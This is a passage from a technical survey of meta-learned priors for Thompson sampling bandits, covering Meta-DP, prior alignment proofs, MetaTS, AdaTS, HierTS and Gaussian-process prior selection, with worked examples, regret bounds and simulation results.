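Here x is a list of d features of the period or the customer, and ⟨α, x⟩ is the sum of those features weighted by the coefficients α. The α coefficients set the level of demand, and the β coefficients set its response to the price. Each product's 2d coefficients, written θ, are drawn independently from a Gaussian prior N(θ*, Σ*), which the shop does not know.

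Suppose there are no features, α = 1.2 and β = −0.3. Expected revenue is then p·(1.2 − 0.3p), which is highest at a price of 2. Thompson sampling charges the price that would be best for the α and β it has drawn. The algorithm can estimate only α + pβ from sales at a single price, so it begins each task by alternating between the lowest and highest allowed prices until it can estimate every coefficient. The number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with n and m.

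Meta-DP, the version for a known covariance, uses a number of exploratory tasks proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. It then averages the least-squares estimates of θ from past products and runs Thompson sampling with that average as the prior mean, without widening the prior. The estimates use all rounds, which risks the bias discussed above, but Bastani and colleagues note that using only the initial rounds would give the same guarantee.

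Meta-DP++ also estimates the covariance, and for this it uses only the initial rounds. Later prices depend on the prior learned from earlier products, so estimates based on them would not be independent across products. Before task i, the algorithm adds

c·√(d·log(2m²n)/i)

to the estimated variance of every coefficient, where c depends on the noise and on known limits for the true variances. The margin shrinks as 1/√i, at the same rate as the error in the estimated covariance.

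The constant that the proof requires is far too large for practical use. In the paper's main simulation, with 700 products, 300 rounds and five features, the true variance of each coefficient is 0.2. Even at the last product and with no noise in the initial rounds, the formula would add about 21 to the variance, making the prior almost flat.

### Prior alignment

Bastani and colleagues bound the extra regret from learning the prior by comparing the plug-in algorithm with a meta oracle, which is the same algorithm given the true prior. Their proof, known as prior alignment, uses the randomness of the initial rewards to cancel the error in the prior mean.

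If an arm has noise variance 1, prior variance 0.25 and four initial pulls, the data and the prior have equal weight in the posterior mean. An estimated prior mean that is 0.1 too low then puts the plug-in algorithm's posterior mean 0.05 below the oracle's, given the same rewards. If the plug-in algorithm's average reward happened to be 0.1 higher than the oracle's, the two posteriors would be identical, and so would the expected rewards in all remaining rounds. A difference of 0.1 is small compared with the standard deviation of the average of four rewards, which is 0.5. The distribution of averages and the same distribution shifted by 0.1 overlap by 92 per cent. With an error of 0.01 in the prior mean, the overlap is over 99 per cent.

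The plug-in algorithm's regret is therefore a slightly reweighted version of the oracle's regret. The extra regret in a task is a small fraction of the oracle's own, which is of order √n. The total variation bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is looser because it allows the two algorithms to part ways in every round. The fraction is proportional to the error in the prior mean, which is of order 1/√i before task i. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m is about 2√m, the total over m tasks is of order √(mn). With the dependence on d, and including the exploratory tasks, the bound for Meta-DP is

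d²·√(mn) + d³·√n,

up to constants and logarithms. Starting afresh has a bound of d²·m·√n, which grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

Alignment is harder when the covariance is estimated. A Gaussian posterior's covariance depends on the prices the algorithm charged but not on the resulting sales, so no sales outcome can make the two posteriors' covariances equal. Bastani and colleagues align the means, then bound the remaining difference with importance weights, which are the ratios of a draw's probability under one posterior to its probability under the other. Widening keeps these ratios from becoming too large. For d features, m products and n rounds, the resulting bound is of order d⁴·√m·n^(3/2), which improves on starting afresh only when m exceeds about d⁴n². With five features and 300 rounds, that threshold is about 56 million products, ignoring constants and logarithms.

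### Simulated products and car loans

The experiments needed far fewer products. With a known covariance and 700 products, Thompson sampling without a learned prior had 39 per cent more Bayes regret than Meta-DP and 48 per cent more than the oracle. Meta-DP's regret was therefore about 6 per cent above the oracle's, and nearly all of that difference arose in the exploratory tasks.

The comparison probably overstates Meta-DP's advantage, because the algorithm without a learned prior uses a very wide one. The paper's formula sets that prior's variance to about 80 in this setting, 400 times the true value. A moderately wide prior might have closed part of the gap. Bastani and colleagues also tried a hierarchical version of Thompson sampling, which draws a prior mean at random from its posterior before each task. It did better than starting afresh on each task but worse than Meta-DP once there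 were many products, apparently because the extra draw led to too much exploration.

When the covariance was unknown, Meta-DP++ had much lower regret than both starting afresh and a version without widening. That version did worst just after the exploratory tasks, when its estimate was least accurate, and later accumulated regret at nearly the same rate as Meta-DP++. Under the theoretical schedule, Meta-DP++ would have explored through all 700 products, so the simulation must have used a much shorter exploratory phase.

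The second test used 208,085 applications to an American online car lender from 2002 to 2004. Bastani and colleagues divided the loans by state, length and type of car into 589 products, with about 350 applications each on average. Meta-DP++ again did better than the alternatives, although the Gaussian prior and linear demand model were only approximations. The results are averages over 100 random orderings of the products, which makes the products exchangeable, so this test cannot show how changes over time would affect the method.

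### A bound that holds for shorter learning

Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2022), in *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update*, reduce the added regret from an unknown covariance. They point out a weakness in the earlier proof for that case. Even if the two posterior means agree after the initial rounds, they diverge again, because algorithms with different covariances update differently on the same data. They therefore align the covariances as well.

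Actions are vectors, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, and each task has its own vector θ of d coefficients, drawn from a Gaussian prior. Every task starts with τ rounds of random actions, where τ is of order d up to logarithmic factors. The plug-in algorithm's widened prior contains less information than the true prior, so the algorithm needs slightly more informative actions than the oracle to reach the same posterior covariance. For each set of actions the algorithm might take, a slightly different set would give the oracle the same covariance. Once the covariances match, differences in the reward noise can make the posterior means match, as before.

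This argument needs actions that can vary continuously. Peleg and colleagues assume that the algorithm can choose any vector up to a given length, or that the available vectors are random draws from a suitable distribution. An ordinary bandit with K fixed arms does not satisfy this assumption, because an algorithm can pull an arm only a whole number of times. The proof does not need the assumption if the prior covariance is known. Either way, it requires a known noise variance and known bounds on the prior mean and on the eigenvalues of the prior covariance.

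The estimators are the same as in step 4, and they use only the τ exploratory rounds of each task. Widening then makes the estimated covariance at least as large as the true one in every direction, with high probability. Under these conditions, the extra regret in one task is at most

C·(oracle's Bayes regret) + a small remainder,

where C is proportional to the error in the prior mean plus τ times the error in the covariance, up to logarithmic factors. The errors must be small enough for the bound to apply, but this limit hardly depends on the length of the task. Over m tasks, the cost of learning the prior is of order d^(5/2)·√(mn), after about d³ exploratory tasks. For five features, d³ is 125, compared with 56 million for Meta-DP++, again without constants and logarithms.

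In both papers, the oracle also has to make the exploratory rounds at the start of every task, although it is given the prior and may not need them. The comparison therefore leaves out the regret from these rounds. In the setting of Peleg and colleagues, this regret is of order m·d and keeps growing with each task. It is minor when tasks are long, but it can outweigh the benefit of the prior when they are short.

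Peleg and colleagues simulated 10,000 tasks of 200 rounds, with five coefficients and 20 random actions in each round. A version that estimated the prior only from exploratory rounds recovered the prior mean accurately. Versions that used all rounds kept a bias in the mean but learned the covariance faster, and they had lower regret. The best version had no exploratory rounds at the start of tasks. All three beat Thompson sampling with an uninformed prior, and the versions that used more data matched or beat an algorithm that knew the true mean but assumed uncorrelated coefficients. In this simulation, having too little data did more harm than the bias. Peleg and colleagues replaced the theoretical widening constant with 10 for the version that used only exploratory rounds and with 1 for the other two.

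### Tasks with several steps

*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the plug-in method from bandits to finite-horizon decision processes, in which an episode lasts H steps and an action affects the next state as well as the current reward. Each task consists of n episodes of the same process. For each step, the algorithm learns a prior for the coefficients of the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward of an action if all later choices are optimal.

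The algorithm estimates backwards from the last step, where it regresses rewards on features of the state and action. At each earlier step, it regresses the reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. It then averages the coefficients over past tasks, estimates and widens their covariance if necessary, and runs Thompson sampling. Errors at late steps carry over to earlier ones. The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high, and averaging over tasks may not remove this bias.

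With S states, A actions and a known covariance, learning the prior adds regret of order H⁴·S^(3/2)·√(A·n·m) after about H² exploratory tasks. With an unknown covariance, the factor √n becomes n^(3/2) and the exploratory phase grows to about H²n² tasks, the same dependence on n as for Meta-DP++.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that recommends five of ten products in sequence, where a customer's reaction to one product affects the chance of liking the next. Thompson sampling without a learned prior had 32 per cent higher Bayes regret than the plug-in method. The plug-in method did slightly better than the oracle, whose "true" prior was a Gaussian approximation. A plug-in bandit algorithm that ignored later steps learned quickly, but Thompson sampling without a learned prior eventually overtook it.

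### A budget example

How soon the plug-in approach starts to help depends on what it has to learn. In one example, each task has 200 rounds and offers a known arm that always gives a reward of 0 and a new arm whose mean is drawn from N(−0.5, 0.25). The noise variance is 1. To allow exact calculation, we replace Thompson sampling with a simpler rule that tries the new arm for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps whichever arm has the higher posterior mean.

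An algorithm that starts each task with the prior N(0, 1) would choose nine trial rounds, the best number under that prior. The trial rounds lose 4.5 on average and the later rounds gain about 3.1, so the average total reward is −1.43 per task. Under the true prior, four trial rounds are close to the best choice and give an average total reward of 0.46.

Here the plug-in algorithm starts from scratch in each of the first j tasks, then averages their results to estimate the prior mean. We assume for now that the prior variance is known. The table shows the algorithm's average reward in a later task with four trial rounds.

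| Exploratory tasks (j) | Exploratory rounds on the new arm | Average reward per later task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.99 |
| 2 | 18 | −1.68 |
| 3 | 27 | −0.92 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 270 | 0.34 |
| True prior | – | 0.46 |

Estimating the prior from three tasks and 27 exploratory rounds is enough to beat the average of −1.43 from starting afresh. The first phase does no worse than starting afresh, because both algorithms do the same thing during it. After a single task, though, the estimate is so poor that using it is much worse than ignoring it.

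Learning the variance takes longer. With nine trial rounds per task, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.51/√(j − 1). This error falls to half the true variance only after about 18 tasks, or roughly 160 exploratory rounds. If the mean is right but the estimated variance is half the true value, the average reward is −0.75. At twice the true value it is −0.40, so it is sensible to widen the prior somewhat. At four times the true value it falls to −1.76, which is worse than starting afresh. An estimate near zero gives −2.00, because the algorithm loses reward on the four trials and then always rejects the new arm.

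Theoretical guarantees are a poor guide to such budgets. For simple regret, Azizi and colleagues bound the extra regret from learning the prior by a term of order n·√m, while the oracle's total simple regret is at most of order m·√(K/n). The first bound is smaller only when m exceeds about n³/K, which is 100,000 tasks for ten arms and 100 rounds, ignoring constants.

### Tasks that drift or do not belong together

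All of these results assume that the tasks are independent draws from one prior. Suppose instead that the prior mean rises by 0.02 with every task, while the prior variance stays at 0.25. After 100 tasks, the average over past tasks is about 1 too low for the next one. The drift also spreads out the past means, which raises the estimated variance to about 0.58. The new prior mean stays within about 1.7 estimated standard deviations of the past average, however long the steady drift continues. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to exclude the new arm, but its prior becomes too wide to be of much use.

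A sudden change is more dangerous after a long stable period, because the estimated prior is then narrow. If the mean jumps after 1,000 tasks, the average takes another 1,000 tasks to move halfway to the new value. Before then, the algorithm may stop pulling the arms whose rewards would reveal the change. Exploratory rounds in every task guard against this.

The same rounds can reveal the problem. Before each task, the estimated prior predicts the average reward x̄ of an arm's k exploratory pulls. The standardised error of that prediction is

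z = (x̄ − μ̂₀)/√(σ̂₀² + σ²/k),

where μ̂₀ and σ̂₀² are the estimated prior mean and variance. If the tasks are comparable and there are enough of them, these errors have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, with no pattern over time. A run of errors with the same sign suggests drift. Two clusters suggest that the data mix different kinds of task, and a few very large errors suggest outliers. A site can also start afresh in a random one in twenty tasks and compare the rewards, which directly tests whether the learned prior helps.

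For slow drift, the simplest remedy is to average the estimates from only the last L tasks. Increasing L makes the average less noisy but more outdated. If one task's estimate has variance v and the prior mean moves by δ per task, the expected squared error is about v/L + (δL/2)², which is smallest at L = (2v/δ²)^(1/3). With nine exploratory rounds per task and the drift above, that is about 12 tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) models how the tasks change so that the algorithm can anticipate the next one.

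If the tasks are of different kinds, the statistician can estimate a separate prior for each group, but each estimate then uses fewer tasks. Other methods assume a weaker similarity than a shared prior. *Thompson Sampling for Robust Transfer in Multi-Task Bandits* (Wang, Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2022) shares data between tasks that are similar but not identical, with nearly optimal guarantees. *Non-stationary Bandits and Meta-Learning with a Small Set of Optimal Arms* (Azizi, György and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that a small set of arms contains the best arm for every task, and its method also works without being told where one task ends and the next begins. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandit Algorithms* (2023) allows a minority of tasks to break this pattern, with a guarantee that weakens gradually as the number of exceptions grows.

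## Keeping a probability distribution over possible priors

A plug-in algorithm acts on a single estimate of the prior, even if that estimate is based on only a few tasks. A hierarchical algorithm instead starts with a hyperprior, a probability distribution over possible priors, and updates it after every task. As long as several priors remain plausible, all of them influence which arms the algorithm pulls. The user does not have to choose a margin for widening the estimated prior, but does have to specify the hyperprior.

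### Two candidate priors

The simplest hyperprior is a short list of candidate priors with a probability for each. After each task, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities according to how well each candidate predicted the task's rewards.

*Meta-Thompson Sampling* uses an example with two arms, 0–1 rewards and two candidates. Under candidate A, arm 1's success probability comes from Beta(6, 2), which has a mean of 0.75, and arm 2's comes from Beta(2, 6), which has a mean of 0.25. Candidate B swaps the two arms. Each candidate starts with a probability of one half. If an arm has s successes and f failures, the probability of that sequence under a Beta(α, β) prior is

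[α(α+1)…(α+s−1)]·[β(β+1)…(β+f−1)] / [(α+β)(α+β+1)…(α+β+s+f−1)].

Suppose the first task produces three successes and one failure on arm 1, and one failure on arm 2. Arm 1's rewards have probability (6·7·8)·2/(8·9·10·11) = 0.085 under A and (2·3·4)·6/(8·9·10·11) = 0.018 under B, a ratio of 4.7. The failure on arm 2 has probability 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B, which triples the ratio to 14. After one task, A has a probability of 14/15, or 93 per cent.

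The terms for how the algorithm chose its pulls cancel out of this calculation, as they do in the marginal likelihood of Adusumilli and colleagues, so adaptive sampling does not distort the result.

### MetaTS: drawing a prior for each task

The algorithm in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, MetaTS, applies the idea of Thompson sampling one level up:

1. At the start of a task, draw one prior at random from the current distribution over priors.
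2. Run ordinary Thompson sampling with that prior for all n rounds.
3. Update the distribution over priors with the task's rewards, and return to step 1.

In the example, MetaTS would use candidate A as the prior for the second task with probability 14/15, and candidate B otherwise. Because it sometimes uses B, it pulls arm 2 more often than it would with A alone, which helps check whether A is right.

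With Gaussian rewards, the list can become a continuum. Let an arm's mean in each task come from a Gaussian with unknown centre μ₀ and known variance σ₀², and let the hyperprior on μ₀ be N(c, V). If the algorithm pulls the arm k times in a task, the average reward x̄ varies around μ₀ with variance σ₀² + σ²/k. The whole task therefore counts as one noisy observation of μ₀, and the update is

1/V_new = 1/V + 1/(σ₀² + σ²/k),

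c_new = V_new·[c/V + x̄/(σ₀² + σ²/k)].

Pulling the arm once in a task adds 1/(σ₀² + σ²) to the precision 1/V. Further pulls in the same task increase the total added, but never beyond 1/σ₀², because even the arm's exact mean is only one draw from the prior. A task in which the algorithm never pulls the arm adds nothing.

In the previous section's budget example, a known arm always gave 0, and a new arm had a prior variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1. With a hyperprior of N(0, 0.75) on μ₀, the new arm's mean has the distribution N(0, 1) before any task, which was the prior for starting afresh in that example. The table covers three tasks, and its last column is the remaining variance of μ₀ plus the prior variance of 0.25.

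| Task | Pulls | Average reward | Variance of the average around μ₀ | Distribution of μ₀ after the task | Distribution of the next task's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.50 | N(−0.48, 0.30) | N(−0.48, 0.55) |
| 2 | 12 | −0.3 | 0.33 | N(−0.39, 0.16) | N(−0.39, 0.41) |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 | N(−0.52, 0.14) | N(−0.52, 0.39) |

After the first task, 1/V is 1/0.75 + 1/0.5 = 3.33, so V is 0.30, and the centre is 0.30 × (−0.8/0.5) = −0.48. A plug-in algorithm with the same known variances would have moved its centre to −0.8. The poor reward in the third task has little influence because it comes from a single pull. A plain average of the three tasks would give −0.87 instead of −0.52.

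### AdaTS: averaging over the remaining uncertainty

The random draw in MetaTS can keep it from trying the new arm for a whole task. Before the second task in the table, MetaTS draws μ₀ from N(−0.48, 0.30), and about once in forty times the draw is below −1.55. With the prior N(−1.55, 0.25), Thompson sampling tries the new arm in about one round in a thousand, so it has an 18 per cent chance of trying it at all in a task of 200 rounds.

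AdaTS, the algorithm in *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits*, replaces the draw with an average:

1. At the start of a task, average the possible priors, each weighted by its current probability.
2. Run Thompson sampling with the averaged prior for n rounds.
3. Update the distribution over priors with the task's rewards, and return to step 1.

In the Gaussian case, the averaged prior is N(c, V + σ₀²), shown in the last column of the table. In the second task, until AdaTS first pulls the new arm, it has a 26 per cent chance in each round of drawing a value above 0 for that arm. MetaTS has the same chance in the first round, averaged over its draw of μ₀. The two algorithms differ afterwards because MetaTS still uses the μ₀ it drew as if it were the true value. If it drew −0.9 and the new arm's first reward is 1, its posterior mean for the arm is −0.52, compared with 0.05 for AdaTS.

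The term V widens the prior by an amount that Bayes' rule determines. In the example, V falls from 0.75 before the first task to 0.14 after the third, then shrinks roughly as 1/m. Bastani and colleagues also tried drawing a prior mean at random before each task and found that this explored too much, a problem AdaTS avoids.

Beta priors are less convenient, because no tractable hyperprior for them keeps its form under updating. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* therefore uses a finite list of candidates, which makes the averaged prior a mixture in which the arms are no longer independent. In the two-candidate example, a success on arm 1 makes candidate A more likely and so lowers the expected reward of arm 2. Thompson sampling can still run exactly by drawing a candidate in each round according to the candidates' current probabilities, then drawing the arms' means from their posterior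 under that candidate.

### Tasks played at the same time

MetaTS and AdaTS finish one task before they start the next. On a site that recommends films, each user is a task, and thousands of users are active at once. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits*, cover this case with hierarchical Thompson sampling, or HierTS. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prior mean from its current distribution, given all rewards from all tasks.
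2. For every task that needs a choice in this round, draw the arms' means from their posterior, given the drawn prior mean and the task's own rewards.
3. In each of these tasks, pull the arm with the highest draw.
4. Update the distribution over the prior mean with the new rewards.

Because HierTS draws a new prior mean in every round, a bad draw lasts only one round. Averaged over that draw, the sampled arm means in each task follow their exact posterior given all the data. If tasks arrive one at a time, HierTS therefore chooses arms with the same probabilities as AdaTS. The set of active tasks may change from round to round in any way that depends on past data.

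Hong and colleagues bound the Bayes regret by splitting the uncertainty about each arm into two parts. Suppose the algorithm has pulled an arm k times in the current task, and let s² = 1/(1/σ₀² + k/σ²) be the posterior variance that would remain if μ₀ were known. The actual posterior variance is

s² + (s²/σ₀²)²·V,

where V is the current variance of μ₀, including what the present task has revealed. At the start of the second task in the table, this is 0.25 + 0.30, so more than half of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the prior. After four pulls it is 0.125 + 0.047, and the share has fallen to 27 per cent. Data from the task itself thus reduce the effect of an unknown prior even before the algorithm has learned that prior well.

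### How the bounds compare

The bound for MetaTS applies to Gaussian rewards and a known prior variance. Up to constants and logarithms, the Bayes regret over m tasks is at most

m·√K·[√(n + Kσ²/σ₀²) − √(Kσ²/σ₀²)] + K·n²·√m + K·m + n.

The first term bounds the regret of Thompson sampling with the true prior, and K·n²·√m bounds the additional regret from learning the prior. The last two terms account for the first task and for one forced pull of every arm at the end of each task. The proof needs these pulls because it has no lower bound on how often Thompson sampling with a wrong prior pulls each arm.

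As in the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, the factor n² comes from having n chances to make a mistake that lasts up to n rounds. As for Meta-DP, the factor √m comes from errors in the prior mean, which shrink as 1/√i with the task number i.

Such a bound is informative only for very long series of tasks. The total reward available is of order m·n, and n²·√m is smaller than that only when m exceeds n². For n = 200 this means 40,000 tasks, or 160,000 with the factor K included for two arms. The bound falls below m·√(Kn), the usual order of regret with a known prior, only when m exceeds K·n³, which is 16 million tasks for the same n and two arms.

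AdaTS has a much better bound. For K independent arms, again up to constants and logarithms, it is

√(K·m·n) + (m + b)·√(Kn) + K·m, with b = (1 + σ²/σ₀²)·log m.

Here m·√(Kn) is the regret with the true prior, √(Kmn) is the regret from learning the prior mean, and K·m comes from pulling every arm once at the start of each task. The learning term is a fraction 1/√m of the regret with the true prior, or 22 per cent for 20 tasks and 5 per cent for 400. The forced pulls add a fraction √(K/n), or 10 per cent for two arms and 200 rounds, regardless of the number of tasks.

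The term b grows logarithmically with the number of tasks, but it can be large when the prior is narrow. With the values used in the paper's simulations (σ² = 1, σ₀² = 0.01 and 20 tasks), b is about 300, so the guarantee allows as much additional regret as 300 further tasks would bring. The theorem therefore guarantees that learning the prior adds relatively little regret only over a long series of tasks, though a far shorter one than MetaTS needs.

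The improvement comes from counting information instead of mistakes. AdaTS samples from the correct posterior, so its expected regret in any round is at most a constant times the square root of the information it gains in that round, plus a small remainder. This information is partly about the prior mean and partly about the current task. The total amount that m tasks can reveal about one arm's prior mean is at most

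½·log(1 + V·m/(σ₀² + σ²/n)),

where V is the initial hyperprior variance. With V = 0.25, σ₀² = 0.01, σ² = 1 and n = 200, this is 2.9 for 20 tasks and 5.2 for 2,000. Spreading such a slowly growing total over m·n rounds gives regret of order √(mn). The argument does not carry over to MetaTS, which samples from the wrong posterior once it has fixed its draw.

*Improved Bayes Regret Bounds for Multi-Task Hierarchical Bayesian Bandit Algorithms* (Guan and Xiong, 2024) improves the bound on HierTS's total regret from m·√(n·log n·log(mn)) to m·√(n·log n) for linear bandits with infinitely many actions. Both bounds contain a factor of m because every task requires some exploration even when the prior is known. The improvement therefore removes a logarithmic factor but does not give a new rate for the regret due to learning the prior.

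Guan and Xiong also consider problems in which the algorithm pulls several arms per round and observes each reward. They obtain a bound of m·√n·log n for HierTS and m·log(mn)·log n for a hierarchical version of BayesUCB. Ignoring constants, the second bound is lower once √n exceeds log(mn), which for m = 200 tasks occurs at about n = 100 rounds.

### Experiments with ten or twenty tasks

The simulations in both papers use far fewer tasks than the bound for MetaTS would require. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* averages its results over 100 runs, each with 20 tasks of 200 rounds and a new prior drawn from the hyperprior. Its simulations cover three problems: the two Beta candidates described above, a Gaussian bandit with two arms, and a linear bandit with ten arms and two coefficients. In the Gaussian bandit, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the hyperprior, 0.1 for the prior and 1 for the noise,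 so tasks in the same run are much more alike than tasks from different runs.

The experiments compared MetaTS with Thompson sampling given the true prior and with Thompson sampling that starts afresh on every task. In the Gaussian and linear problems, the version that starts afresh used a prior with the correct overall variance, 0.5² + 0.1², so it was a fairer baseline than the one with a very wide prior in the simulations of Bastani and colleagues. After a few tasks, the regret of MetaTS grew at nearly the same rate as with the true prior in all three problems. The part of the regret bound that depends on the prior is 5.9 with the true prior and 11.6 without it, which suggests how much there was to gain. The advantage of MetaTS persisted with eight arms but largely disappeared when the prior's standard deviation rose to 0.5, because tasks then differ from one another as much as the possible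 prior means do, and past tasks help little.

*No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* repeats the Gaussian experiment and reports that AdaTS had about 30 per cent less regret than MetaTS. Doubling the hyperprior's standard deviation to 1 greatly increased MetaTS's regret, because the priors it drew early on could then be far from the true one. AdaTS's regret stayed close to that of the algorithm given the true prior. In a linear bandit with the same wide hyperprior, AdaTS had less than a third of MetaTS's regret.

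AdaTS also worked on data that did not come from its model. In each round of one test, it chose among 30 images of handwritten digits. An image of the target digit gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and any other image with probability 0.1. The target stayed the same for ten tasks of 200 rounds. By the second task, the average of the images AdaTS chose in the first round looked like the target digit. A harder test, which used characters from many alphabets and only ten rounds per task, gave a similar result. The rewards were not Gaussian, and the hyperprior was a generic N(0, 1) for each coefficient. However, the covariance of the prior came from separate training images, so AdaTS only had to learn the mean.

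Both papers test the effect of a wrong hyperprior by setting its standard deviation to three times or one third of the correct value. Neither change had a major effect on AdaTS. MetaTS's regret changed somewhat, and in some cases fell, but the algorithm never failed badly.

The update formula shows why. If the standard deviation of 0.5 is cut to a third, the hyperprior has a precision of 36. A single task with 100 pulls of an arm adds 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 to the precision, which outweighs the hyperprior. An arm pulled only once per task adds about 1 per task, so the hyperprior would take about 36 tasks to lose half its weight. The simulations also kept the hyperprior's centre correct, so they did not test a narrow hyperprior whose centre ranks the arms wrongly.

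### Recommending one arm at the end of each task

Azizi and colleagues analyse both approaches for simple regret, which depends only on the final recommendation, and a hyperprior again leads to a better guarantee than a point estimate. Their Bayesian algorithm starts from a hyperprior, and its simple regret, summed over m tasks, is of order m/√n up to logarithms. Their frequentist algorithm estimates the prior from past tasks, which adds to the bound the n·√m term discussed in the previous section.

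If an algorithm recommends the arm it pulled in a randomly chosen one of its n rounds, its expected simple regret is its ordinary regret divided by n. For AdaTS, this turns the learning term √(Kmn) into √(Km/n), which is a small part of the total once there are many tasks. The frequentist algorithm has the worse bound, but it needs no hyperprior, and Azizi and colleagues can analyse it in more settings. Both results are upper bounds, so the difference between them may not match the difference in performance.

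### A list of priors for correlated arms

A finite list is also useful when there is only one task but its arms are related. Suppose the arms are 500 settings of a machine, and similar settings give similar results. A Gaussian process prior for this problem makes the means of any set of arms jointly Gaussian, with correlations given by a function called the kernel. The kernel determines, for example, how quickly the mean reward can change from one setting to the next. Because the arms share a kernel, rewards from a single task help identify which kernel is right.

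Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, study two ways to choose among L candidate priors during such a task. HP-GP-TS samples a prior from the list. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a candidate prior with its current probability, then draw a reward function from the posterior under that candidate.
2. Pull the arm with the highest value of the drawn function.
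3. Multiply each candidate's probability by the density of the new reward under that candidate's prediction, and rescale.

PE-GP-TS eliminates priors that predict badly and needs no hyperprior. It draws a function from each remaining candidate prior and pulls the arm with the highest value in any of these functions. It then records the prediction error of the candidate that produced this value, and removes a candidate once its errors add up to more than a threshold. Only the candidate that produced the highest value can be removed, so one that always predicts low rewards may stay forever without influencing any choice.

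For HP-GP-TS, Sandberg and Chehreghani prove that the Bayes regret over n rounds is at most of order

√(n·γ·log n) + L·√n,

where γ is a limit on how much the rewards can reveal about the function. It is a sum over the candidates, each counted for its expected share of the rounds, which equals its probability under the hyperprior. For smooth kernels γ grows only like a power of log n, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The same algorithm had appeared in 2023 under another name, but Sandberg and Chehreghani show that the original proof was invalid. They also find errors in an earlier proof for linear bandits with a mixture prior.

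The bound for PE-GP-TS could grow in proportion to n. Ignoring logarithms, one of its terms is proportional to √(n·S), where S is the sum over all rounds of the variance of the best arm's mean under the true prior. If the algorithm neglects that arm, the variance stays at a fixed level, so S and the term both grow in proportion to n. Sandberg and Chehreghani do not show that this cannot happen.

The algorithms ran on simulated problems with 500 arms and 500 rounds, repeated 500 times. In one test with six candidate kernels, HP-GP-TS had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior, and it used the correct kernel in 63 per cent of the rounds. The elimination algorithms used the correct kernel in about 17 per cent, which is no better than choosing one of the six at random, and on average they removed at most one candidate. An earlier elimination algorithm based on upper confidence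 bounds chose the roughest kernel more than 96 per cent of the time, because that kernel leaves the most uncertainty about unpulled arms and so gives the highest upper bounds.

The same test compares a distribution over priors with a point estimate. One variant always used the candidate that was most probable at the time, which is the plug-in approach applied to a list. It picked the correct kernel in 62.9 per cent of rounds, almost as often as HP-GP-TS, but its regret was much higher and varied more between runs because it sometimes explored too little. In two other tests, in which the candidates differed in how quickly the function varied or in which inputs mattered, the variant was only slightly worse than HP-GP-TS. Keeping several priors seems to help mainly by preventing occasional large failures.

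In theory, the regret of HP-GP-TS can grow with the length of the list. In the simulations, it did not grow when the list went from 8 to 128 candidates that differed only in how quickly the function varied, or when it went from 5 to 16 candidates that depended on different inputs. In the second set of simulations, the regret of the elimination algorithms grew roughly with the square root of the list's length.

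### When the true prior is not on the list

The proofs for both algorithms assume that one of the candidates is the true prior. If none is, more data can increase the probability that the algorithm assigns to a wrong prior. In the earlier example, the new arm has a prior variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1. If the true prior mean is 0 but the list contains only −0.5 and 0.7, each task with four pulls adds 0.24 on average to the log-odds in favour of −0.5, the closer candidate. After 500 tasks, the log-odds average 120, with a standard deviation of 38. The algorithm then assigns almost all its probability to the prior under which new arms are worse on average than the known one, although they are equally good on average. A finer list, such as one with a candidate every 0.1, would largely remove this error.

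Sandberg and Chehreghani's tests on real data give some evidence that a list of approximate priors can be enough. They used sensor readings from a laboratory, Californian roads and rainfall stations in the Pacific Northwest. They estimated the candidate priors from separate stretches of the earlier data and ran the algorithms on the final third, so no candidate was exactly right. HP-GP-TS had the lowest regret or was within one standard error of it on all three data sets. PE-GP-TS had the lowest average regret on the road data.

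### Who chooses the hyperprior?

One objection to using a hyperprior is that someone who does not know the right prior is unlikely to know the right distribution over priors. Hong and colleagues, for example, assume a known hyperprior in their analysis but estimate its parameters from past data for their experiments, which is empirical Bayes applied to the hyperprior.

The usual reply is that errors in the hyperprior matter less, because every task provides evidence about the same prior mean. In the example with four pulls per task, the hyperprior has 40 per cent of the weight in the estimate of μ₀ after one task, 6 per cent after ten and less than 1 per cent after a hundred. A fixed prior has the same influence at the start of every task. Making the hyperprior very wide also does little harm. Raising its variance from 0.75 to 100 raises the remaining variance of μ₀ after ten tasks from 0.047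 to 0.050. A very wide hyperprior causes extra exploration mostly in the first task, whereas an overly wide fixed prior causes it in every task.

This reply holds only if the algorithm keeps collecting data on every arm. Suppose the hyperprior on the new arm's μ₀ is N(−3, 0.01). AdaTS then starts with the prior N(−3, 0.26) and tries the new arm with a probability of about 2 in a billion per round. It gets no rewards from the arm, so the hyperprior never changes, and the error lasts through all the tasks instead of just one. With four forced pulls per task, the data would carry as much weight as the hyperprior after 50 tasks. The forced pulls in the proofs for MetaTS and AdaTS are therefore useful in practice too, unless the hyperprior is wide enough that the algorithm tries every arm anyway.

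More tasks also do not correct the parts of the model that the hyperprior leaves fixed. The Gaussian versions of MetaTS, AdaTS and HierTS learn the prior mean but take the prior variance σ₀² as given. If someone sets σ₀² to 0.01 when the true value is 0.25 and the true mean is −0.5, AdaTS learns the mean correctly and ends up with the prior N(−0.5, 0.1²). This is the same narrow prior that kept Thompson sampling from ever trying a good arm in the earlier example. One way to avoid fixing the variance is to use a list of candidate priors with different variances. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* leaves open whether there is an efficient extension to an unknown covariance. *Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* (2025) estimates the covariance across bandits from the data.

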